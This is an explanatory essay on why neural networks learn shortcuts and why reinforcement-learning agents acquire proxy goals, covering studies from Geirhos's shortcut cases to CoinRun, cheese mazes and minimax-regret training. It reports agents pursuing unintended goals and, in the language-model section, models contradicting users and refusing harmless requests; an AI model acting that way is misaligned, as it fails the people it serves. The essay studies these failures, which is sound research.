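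If a description-length bias applies to agents, even small differences in description length could matter. Both goals need the same ability to get through a maze, so they differ only in how the target is specified. If P(f) halves with every extra bit, a target that takes five more bits to specify is 32 times less common among random weights, however long the rest of the program is. But researchers have measured such probabilities mainly for functions that give one answer to each input. An agent's goal is expressed over a sequence of moves, and no one has yet counted how often random weights produce each goal.

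## When an easy feature beats a more reliable one

Networks favour simple functions, and a simple function can fit the training data by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases of this. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

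Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It gives the right answers on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. A network that has only memorised its training data fails even on new data from the same source. Developers usually notice this, because they hold back part of their data for testing. They can easily miss a shortcut, because it works on the held-back data too.

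A toy example shows that many different rules can pass the usual test. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. It used location, and did no better than guessing on pictures where location no longer indicated the category. The design of convolutional networks prevents this shortcut because they apply the same detectors everywhere in a picture.

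Location works as a rule for the pictures the network was trained on. It counts as a shortcut only because people had a different rule in mind, and the network could not have determined from those pictures which rule they meant.

### The rats that smelled the paint

Geirhos and colleagues also tell a story about rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by telling apart the colours of its walls. This was surprising, because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer navigate the maze.

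The paper's only source for the story is a footnote. The neuroscientist Nicholas Rawlins told the story to Felix Wichmann, one of the paper's authors, in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in November 2019. A co-author has since said that it happened in Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford. Rawlins was in a position to know, so the story is better sourced than many such anecdotes. But the paper cites no published experiment, and does not say how many rats there were, which colours they saw or how the experimenters removed the smell.

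The colours matter because rats can see some of them, though they are poor at distinguishing nearby wavelengths. *Conserved visual capacity of rats under red light* describes two kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the rat's eye, one most sensitive to ultraviolet and the other to green. Paints can also differ in brightness. The story illustrates a shortcut well, but it is weak evidence about how often animals take shortcuts. Kamin's experiments on overshadowing and blocking are much better evidence that one cue can keep an animal from learning about another. Geirhos and colleagues mention blocking as a related phenomenon.

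### Networks that ignore the better feature

A network might use a shortcut only when the alternative is no better on the training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks would also use a simple feature that was worse. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. Their simplest feature ranged from 0.1 to 1 for one class and from −1 to −0.1 for the other, so a single cut separates them. For a more complex feature, the classes alternated in five or seven bands along the number line, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

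To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples, so that the feature no longer predicted the label. The network had depended on that feature if its accuracy fell to chance, and hadn't used it if its accuracy stayed the same.

In one dataset, each example had one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the others together changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The same happened with 249 complex features. But networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and made no errors.

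The group found the same with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. In Teney and colleagues' tests with similar images, networks with other activation functions made more use of the photograph, which suggests that the preference for the digit depends on the network's design.

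Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it could be right at most 95% of the time on average, while each seven-band feature was always right. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, but only about 50% when the simple feature was shuffled, so they had used none of the seven-band features. An extensive search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix this.

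The same networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, more than they could have by using the simple feature alone. They had apparently memorised most of the examples that feature gets wrong. This left few errors to learn the bands from, much as in gradient starvation.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simple feature, a three-band feature and noise. With d inputs, the weights on the simple feature become roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, which hardly move from their starting values. The proof covers only a fixed number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the three-band feature much later.

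All of these datasets were artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and offer one for networks with a single hidden layer. The boundaries between features are much less clear in ordinary photographs.

### Separating reliability from ease

A feature can be easy to use because it takes little computation, or because it is large or appears in many places. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). They built a generator that sets the two properties independently.

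The generator first picks a label y, either +1 or −1. It then draws two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, from bell curves with a spread of 1 centred on yμ_c and yμ_s. A larger μ means that the number's sign matches the label more often. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. Finally, the generator hides both numbers in a list of 100 inputs:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

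Each w is a random direction, and each α is the amplification of one feature. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. The generator can also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing it through one or more random network layers before adding it to the input. The trained network has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

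After training, the group tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c. If the network's answers ŷ are written as +1 and −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

A network's reliance on the shortcut is +1 if it follows only the shortcut and −1 if it follows only the core feature. The statistically best classifier would also use the shortcut a little, because the shortcut carries some information. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus that classifier's reliance.

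When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks preferred the more amplified one. They were still biased towards the shortcut when it was less predictive than the core feature (0.85 against 0.90) but amplified 64 times as much. With these settings, deeper networks were more biased. In a separate comparison with equally predictive features, networks with ReLU or tanh activations were more biased than linear ones. When both features had the same amplification, networks preferred the less deeply nested one.

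Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. But a positive bias doesn't always mean that the network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.90, the best classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network would need a bias above 0.67 to favour the shortcut. One of the group's example networks had a bias of 0.53, so at these settings it would still rely slightly more on the core feature. When the features are equally predictive, the best classifier's reliance is zero, and any positive bias means that the network relies more on the shortcut.

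The group repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. A standard image network favoured the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when that colour was the less predictive feature. In another test, networks classifying birds as land birds or water birds against backgrounds of land or water relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made them rely more on the bird.

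### Why noise protects a linear model

Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments. Yet in the small linear network used earlier to illustrate cue competition, an input three times as large as another ended up with nine tenths of the influence. Those two inputs always agreed, so any division of influence between them fitted the data.

Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes disagreed. With predictivities of 0.90 for the core feature (z_c) and 0.85 for the shortcut (z_s), the examples in which only the core feature is right outnumber those in which only the shortcut is right by 5% of the whole dataset. The single best linear rule then gives z_c about 2.5 times as much weight as z_s. Amplifying the shortcut 64 times makes its best weight 64 times smaller, so its contribution stays the same. But learning speed grows with the square of an input's size, so the core feature, now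 the smaller input, is learned thousands of times more slowly, and a linear model that stops training early can still favour the shortcut.

A large nonlinear network can fit the exceptions in other ways, such as by memorising them, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did. More than one solution can then fit the noisy data, which probably explains why availability matters again.

Hermann and colleagues' mathematical account uses the neural tangent kernel for a very wide network with two layers. They calculated how much the pattern of the network's predictions changes when each feature is rescaled. In a linear network, the two features come out exactly equal. In a ReLU network, the predictions are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

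a × μ

where a is its availability and μ is the distance from before, which sets its predictivity. For μ values of 1.04 and 1.28, the shortcut would come out ahead once it was about 1.24 times as available as the core feature.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The features have the same first eight derivatives and first differ in the ninth. The proof also replaces the true ReLU kernel with a simpler curve and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. The linear result is weaker than it sounds, because a linear kernel learns only one pattern from these data, and rescaling a feature changes the strength of that pattern but not its shape.

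### What a rule costs in bits

The amount of training data also affects which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of describing the training labels briefly. Suppose two people have the same images but only one of them has the labels. That person can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct the rule's predictions. Compared with using the best possible predictor, the cost is

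total cost = model bits + N × excess bits per example

The model bits measure the rule's length. The excess bits measure how much more information each label needs because the rule predicts less well than the best predictor. The theory is that a network learns the rule with the lowest total of model bits plus N times the excess bits, where N is the number of training examples.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.20 excess bits per example, while a more accurate rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and uses 0.05.

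| Training examples | Shortcut | More accurate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,150 bits |
| 6,667 | 1,433 bits | 1,433 bits |
| 20,000 | 4,100 bits | 2,100 bits |

The two totals are equal when 100 + 0.20N = 1,100 + 0.05N, which gives a crossover at N = 1,000 / 0.15, or about 6,667 examples. A less reliable shortcut loses its advantage after fewer examples. If it required 0.35 excess bits per example instead of 0.20, the crossover would be at about 3,333 examples.

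If the two rules predict equally well, however, the shorter one keeps its advantage no matter how many examples there are. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' results for equally predictive features. It would also apply to the red-cross maze, where "go to red" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward. On this account, more mazes of the same kind would never change which one the agent learns.

The account is harder to compare with Shah and colleagues' other result, in which networks preferred a feature that was 95% accurate to perfectly accurate ones. The simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so encoding the labels with it would take about 0.1 bits more per example than with a perfect feature, compared with 1 bit more for random guessing. If the simple feature takes very few bits to describe, the banded rule would need about ten times as many examples to beat it as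 to beat guessing. Shah and colleagues made sure that their training set was large enough for networks to learn the bands alone, but this does not show that it was large enough for the banded rule to beat the simple feature.

Nobody can measure a rule's length directly from a network's weights, so Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They started with very few examples, added more, and summed how much worse the predictions were at each stage than at the end. A rule that networks learn from few examples therefore counts as short. The theory uses how easily networks learn each feature alone to predict which one they will learn when several are present, but it does not explain why some features are easier to learn alone.

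### Coloured digits, and when more data hurts

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks to classify whether handwritten digits were at least 5. In one set of images, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did 75% of the time. Relying on colour results in about 0.81 excess bits per example, which is a lot, but colour is much easier to learn than shape. As predicted, networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

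In a second set of experiments, more data made the networks less robust. The images came in two equally common kinds. In one kind, red meant a high digit and green a low one, and in the other the colours were reversed, so colour alone didn't predict the label. But each kind also had its own 50 patterns, one of which appeared in a column of pixels at the edge of each image. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the kind of image and then use colour to predict the label correctly every time. Shape predicted the label only 85% of the time, because the experimenters had flipped 15% of the labels and coloured the digits to match the flipped labels.

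Memorising 100 patterns is hard, so networks at first did better by using shape. Their reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate number of training images and then declined, as networks trained on larger sets learned the patterns instead. A network that has learned the patterns makes fewer errors on images like those in its training set, but its rule is useless for an image with a new pattern. If there were more patterns to memorise, it should take more images for networks to switch from shape to patterns.

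Across all the versions tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, which strongly supports the account in a simple setting. However, the networks had only two hidden layers, and the theory assumes that each rule uses its own separate set of features. In practice, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other and probably used some of both near the crossover.

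The usual advice to collect more data works only if the intended rule predicts the training labels best. If another rule predicts them better, training on more data will eventually favour that rule, however badly it performs outside the training distribution.

### Shortcuts in large language models

Large language models have far more weights than any of these networks and learn from far more data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested how three sizes of Llama, an open model family, handle misleading patterns during fine-tuning. They planted these patterns, such as a date unrelated to the question in correct answers, in 10% or 90% of the data. Across 162 trained models, the higher share often reduced accuracy, but not always. Models with 70 billion weights may have been more robust than those with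 3 or 8 billion, but the researchers call this inconclusive.

Other researchers have looked for shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied leading models of late 2025, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "2+5=7?". The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the form of the question triggered a contradiction.

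The group built an automatic search for this kind of behaviour. For each Claude model, from smallest to largest, the table gives the share of the search's prompts that made the model misbehave.

| Behaviour in the wrong context | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Analysing a problem while ignoring the user's needs | 12% | 91% | 39% |
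| Writing unnecessary code | 28% | 15% | 32% |

The search was designed to find failures, so these are not everyday failure rates. The largest model did much better on the first two rows but not on the last two. The three models may also have had different training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, allows a cleaner comparison because its versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights were fine-tuned on the same examples. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental habits in each version, such as giving very short answers to questions in Malay. The smallest version showed the habits most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them, and the habits did not decline steadily with size. Later reinforcement learning weakened some habits and strengthened others, but generally did not remove them.

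*SWEET* (2026) found that five open models that reason step by step also relied on irrelevant information in mathematics problems. Editing some of their weights made them more accurate on average, both with and without the irrelevant information, although it made some models worse on some tests. This result is only loosely comparable to the others, because a model can be distracted by a detail without having learned that the detail predicts the answer.

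Murray and colleagues traced several of Tülu 3's habits to its training data. About 250 examples contained a question about when someone had invented something they had not in fact invented, and the right response was to say so. The model learned to deny true inventions as well, including Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod. In those examples, the form of the question always appeared with a false claim, just as the colour and shape of the red cross always appeared together, and the form was apparently easier to learn. Removing the examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions about true inventions. Adding those questions is like adding a worthless black cross to the maze, and it depends on someone having noticed which two features always appeared together in the data.

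## Which goals agents pick up from reinforcement learning

An agent that relies on a shortcut can competently pursue a proxy goal. Researchers have used several simple games, including the red-cross maze, to test which goals agents acquire when more than one would earn the reward.

### A coin that never moved

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that Langosco and colleagues adapted. The agent starts at the left of each level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of jumps. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

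An agent that ignores the coin would still bump into it sometimes, so the group measured how often agents collected invisible coins by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin seems to have influenced them a little. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further.

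A second game used a maze with cheese in the upper right corner. After training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the corner, and made the region larger for each agent. As the region grew, the agents found cheese in other places more often, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

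The third game had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

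### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent had two parts, as agents trained with proximal policy optimization usually do. The actor chooses moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and this estimate is used during training to measure whether a move turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues tested the two parts separately and found that they had learned different things.

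The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. But the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

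The actor therefore seems to have learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "be at the wall". In training, the wall stopped the agent, so the two goals never conflicted. Even if a fix made the critic value the coin correctly, the critic might still train an actor with the wrong goal.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another of the group's mazes, the agent was trained with a yellow diagonal line as the reward, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, but Brown and Young's agents mostly showed the opposite.

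Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at the yellow line. They found that shrinking the picture to the size the network received made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect which object the agent could see. They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that were equally easy to see. Training took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

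The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most of these agents were equally competent at finding their way around, even though the same training procedure had given them different goals.

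This is probably due to how a network receives colour. Each picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. The table shows which grids contain each object when the background is black.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (rewarded in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
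| Red line | visible | absent |
| Green line | absent | visible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid can see the yellow gem but not the green line, while one that relies on the green grid can't see the red line. Agents that seem to prefer "yellow" to "line" may therefore just be going towards whatever is bright in one grid.

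Reliance on the green grid can't fully explain why an agent would choose the green line over the yellow gem, because both appear in that grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested whether agents that preferred a green line to a red one would prefer a yellow gem to a red line, as this explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape also affected its choices.

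Some outcomes were very rare. The researchers trained 512 agents on a white line and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. An experimenter who trained only ten agents would probably have missed it.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, used a simple environment where they could tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals rather than a single one, and it was often impossible to explain why an agent chose one over another. The researchers suggest that small details of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment.

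### The training histories of 298 agents

Studies of one or two tasks can show that an agent acquired a surprising goal, but they provide little evidence about which goals are usually easy to acquire. Brown and Young addressed this by varying the training history systematically. They trained one agent on each of 12 objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents with two stages of training.

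Another 190 agents trained with a worthless second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. The test objects also included green ones and two new shapes, and together they made up the 276 pairs described earlier. For those pairs, one score per object predicted 89.73% of the held-out choices, excluding near-ties.

Agents generally favoured shape over colour, with crosses influencing their later choices most and black least. The maze walls were also black, so the colour did little to make an object stand out, and agents trained on black objects mostly went by shape. How easily an agent learns to seek a colour depends partly on its surroundings.

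Agents trained in two stages kept goals from the first stage. A feature that appeared only in the first training object scored much higher in these agents than in matching agents that had never trained on it, whether or not the two training objects shared another feature. Keeping this preference did not hurt performance in the second stage, because those mazes usually contained nothing that would have drawn the agent away from the reward.

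Agents whose two training objects shared a feature, as in the earlier example of red diamonds followed by red crosses, came to value that feature more and the second object's new feature much less. The order of training could therefore change the result. For example, crosses often scored much lower when they came second and shared a colour with the first object. Order made little difference if the objects had nothing in common.

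Learning curves suggest why agents acquire some goals more easily than others. Most agents did worse for a while after the rewarded object changed, then quickly recovered. Some showed no drop because the new object had a feature they already pursued. Such an agent makes few errors, so training changes it little. Similarly, a rat that already expects a shock learns little about an added light that also signals it.

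Agents trained on more distinct features pursued more of the test objects. A second stage of training often broadened what an agent would seek rather than replacing one goal with another.

### Deriving an agent's goals from its history

Brown and Young's latent policy gradients method predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the network's weights with ten adjustable numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

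v = φ · S w

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. S is a table, the same for every agent, that describes how readily the network learns each feature and how far learning about one feature carries over to another. If the maze contains only that object, the probability that the agent reaches it in time is

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Simulated training adjusts w to increase

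J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the object. The second is largest when p is one half, and stops the simulated agent from becoming completely certain. The constant τ sets the strength of this effect.

Gradient ascent needs the slope of J with respect to w, which has three parts:

dJ/dp = 1 + τ log[(1 − p)/p] = 1 − τv

dp/dv = p(1 − p)

dv/dw = Sᵀφ

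In the first line, (1 − p)/p equals e⁻ᵛ, so its logarithm is −v. Multiplying the three parts gives

∇J = (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so every training step changes w along the same direction. The steps stop when the slope is zero, which happens when v = 1/τ. The final numbers must therefore have the form w₀ + c Sᵀφ, where w₀ is the starting point. Setting the object's value to 1/τ and solving for c gives

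w = w₀ + [(1/τ − v₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

where v₀ is the value the object had before this stage of training. Many settings of w would give the object a value of 1/τ, and this formula picks the one closest to where the agent started. Mathematicians call such a step a projection. Training in several stages is a series of projections, each starting from where the last one ended.

The formula also gives the value of any other object, φ′. If M = SSᵀ, then

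new value of φ′ = old value of φ′ + [φ′ · Mφ / φ · Mφ] × (1/τ − v₀)

The term in square brackets measures how similarly this kind of network treats the two objects. The last bracket is the gap between the training object's old value and its target, which corresponds to surprise in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

### A worked example with red crosses

When Brown and Young fitted the method to all their agents, τ came out at 0.698, so 1/τ is 1.433. In M, red has a strength of 4.52 and the cross shape 8.88. The entry linking them is −0.41, so learning about one slightly reduces the value of the other. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross, the calculation is

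red: 4.52 − 0.41 = 4.10 (from unrounded entries)

cross: 8.88 − 0.41 = 8.47

total: 12.57

value of red = 1.433 × 4.10 / 12.57 = 0.47

value of cross = 1.433 × 8.47 / 12.57 = 0.97

The two values add up to 1.433, apart from rounding, and the cross accounts for about two thirds of that total. The reward never distinguished between the features, so the difference comes entirely from M.

The same calculation, with diamonds added, gives the values after other training histories.

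| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 0.60, so the second stage can add only 0.83. Some of this goes to red, so the cross shape ends up with 0.36 instead of 0.97. The preference for diamonds hardly changes, because the second stage doesn't involve diamonds. The calculation therefore reproduces the strengthening, inhibition and persistence that appeared in the real agents.

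The fitted method gives untrained agents a slight reluctance to pursue anything, though starting from zero keeps the arithmetic short. Using the method's actual starting point makes the contrast larger. The cross ends up with 1.63 when the agent trains only on a red cross, and 0.28 when it trains on a red diamond first.

### How well the predictions hold up

The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. In 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. This figure falls to 79.03% if episodes where the agent reached neither object are removed before near-ties are identified. These scores are for the agents the method was fitted to, but its error was only slightly higher on other agents.

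A version of the method that used only the last stage of training scored 71.69% on the stricter count, so an agent's earlier history matters. A version that used both training objects but ignored their order scored 78.58%, almost as high as the full method. Order can make a large difference to a particular agent, as with the red diamond and the red cross, but it explains little of the variation in this set of agents.

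Brown and Young fitted the method only to one-stage agents, but it also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance. This is stronger evidence for the method than a close fit to the one-stage agents would be.

All of the agents had the same type of network and were trained with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze, in no more than two stages. The preference for shape may be specific to this type of network. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of separate values for its colour and shape, which suits these objects but might not suit goals whose parts depend on each other.

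Each training history also had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed can reverse an agent's preference. The averages are more reliable than comparisons between single agents because each feature appears in many training histories. But they don't measure how much agents with the same history would differ, and that variation would limit the accuracy of any prediction from history.

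### When the intended goal pays slightly more

In most of these games, pursuing the proxy goal earned as much reward in training as pursuing the intended one. But large training sets usually contain at least a few situations where the two goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses what happens when such situations are rare.

The analysis treats training as a collection of levels, such as different mazes. A level doesn't distinguish the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. It does distinguish them if some policy that is best for the proxy earns an intended reward more than C below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the levels the agent meets afterwards.

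Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that acts perfectly in all other levels but earns nothing in these has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact maximum. If it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of that maximum, it can stop at this agent.

The first theorem generalizes this. If α is no larger than ε, the margin within which training stops, then some policy that counts as successfully trained pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls more than βC short of the best intended reward. With β = 0.95 and C = 0.5, for example, a shortfall of at most 0.01 in training becomes a shortfall of more than 0.475 afterwards. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. How likely training is to find it depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the analysis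 leaves out.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret. Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimize that regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary will choose those levels however rare they were originally.

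Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those it meets after training. This guarantee requires an adversary that can find and use the distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct in them. If the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

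### Testing minimax regret in three games

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the agent could learn to seek the dish instead. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. For comparison, they also ran the training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

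Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, produced proxy-seeking agents in the corner and key games unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to produce the intended goal. Under Theorem 1, a proxy can survive in all three games if training isn't precise enough, so the theorem doesn't explain why the thresholds differ. The corner may have been an easier goal to learn than the dish, or pursuing it may have sacrificed less reward in the levels where the cheese was elsewhere.

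The regret-based methods raised the share of distinguishing levels during training. One method estimated the agent's regret in randomly drawn levels, kept those where it was highest, and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The other also made small random changes to the levels it kept. In the corner game, both produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of randomly drawn levels were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training had failed.

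These methods need the best possible reward in a level to calculate regret. When the researchers supplied the exact value from a maze-solving program, the method that edited levels worked in all three games at every share above zero that they tested. Nobody has such a program for most tasks, so the researchers also tried using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level, which worked less well. In the key game, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels where chests were scarce, so their regret in those levels looked too low, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

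When no levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, the adversary had none to select. The editing method could still succeed if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. This is a more powerful version of adding randomly placed coins to CoinRun because developers don't need to know in advance which proxy the agent has learned, though they do need to build a set of possible levels that includes some that distinguish the goal from the proxy.

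### Does bias only break ties?

Researchers disagree about how inductive bias and reward combine. Some think training selects the policies that earn the most reward, and bias only decides between policies that earn the same amount. Others think bias can also leave an agent with a goal that earns less reward than another goal it could have learned. The first view is hard to defend if taken strictly, because real policies almost never earn exactly the same reward. For example, an agent that had memorised the shortest route through every training maze would earn more than one with a good general method that occasionally wasted a step. The remaining disagreement is about whether the first view is a good approximation.

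Much of the argument has concerned a single network, one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and towards the top right corner in others.

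Critics of the tie-breaking view argue that it predicts the network would reliably pursue the cheese, which it did not. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" would have earned the same reward if the cheese had always been in the same corner square. But the cheese's position varied within a five-by-five region, so an agent that simply went to the corner would usually miss it, and only "go to the cheese" would earn the full reward.

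This argument seems hasty, because the network found the cheese in nearly every training maze. A policy such as "head for the top right, and take the cheese when it is close" ties with "go to the cheese" in those mazes but gives different results elsewhere. The network's behaviour is therefore compatible with tie-breaking, though it is evidence against the idea that the tied candidates are all single, simple goals.

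Mini and colleagues found good evidence that the agent had something like this mixed policy. They studied about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, using the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner and both the straight-line and path distances from the point of choice to the cheese. The agent was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was close to the point of choice or to the corner.

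They also found 11 groups of units, out of 128 at one layer of the network, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, within one of these 11 groups, often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze. This method did not work everywhere, and places far from the path to the top right were harder to target.

This shows that the internal signal affects the agent's movements, but not that it represents a goal. The signal might only record where the cheese is, while another part of the network produces the attraction to it. In another test, the researchers subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. The agent then often behaved as if it couldn't see any cheese, which also fits this reading.

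A single fixed goal might still explain the mixture. An agent that valued the cheese and the corner by fixed amounts, and preferred earlier rewards to later ones, would choose the cheese more often when it was near. Peli, one of Mini's co-authors, points out that such an agent's choice should depend only on the number of steps, not on the straight-line distance through walls. The straight-line distance from the point of choice seemed to affect the choice, but the evidence is weak. It was closely correlated with the number of steps, dropping either one from the model hardly reduced its accuracy, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the straight-line distance added nothing.

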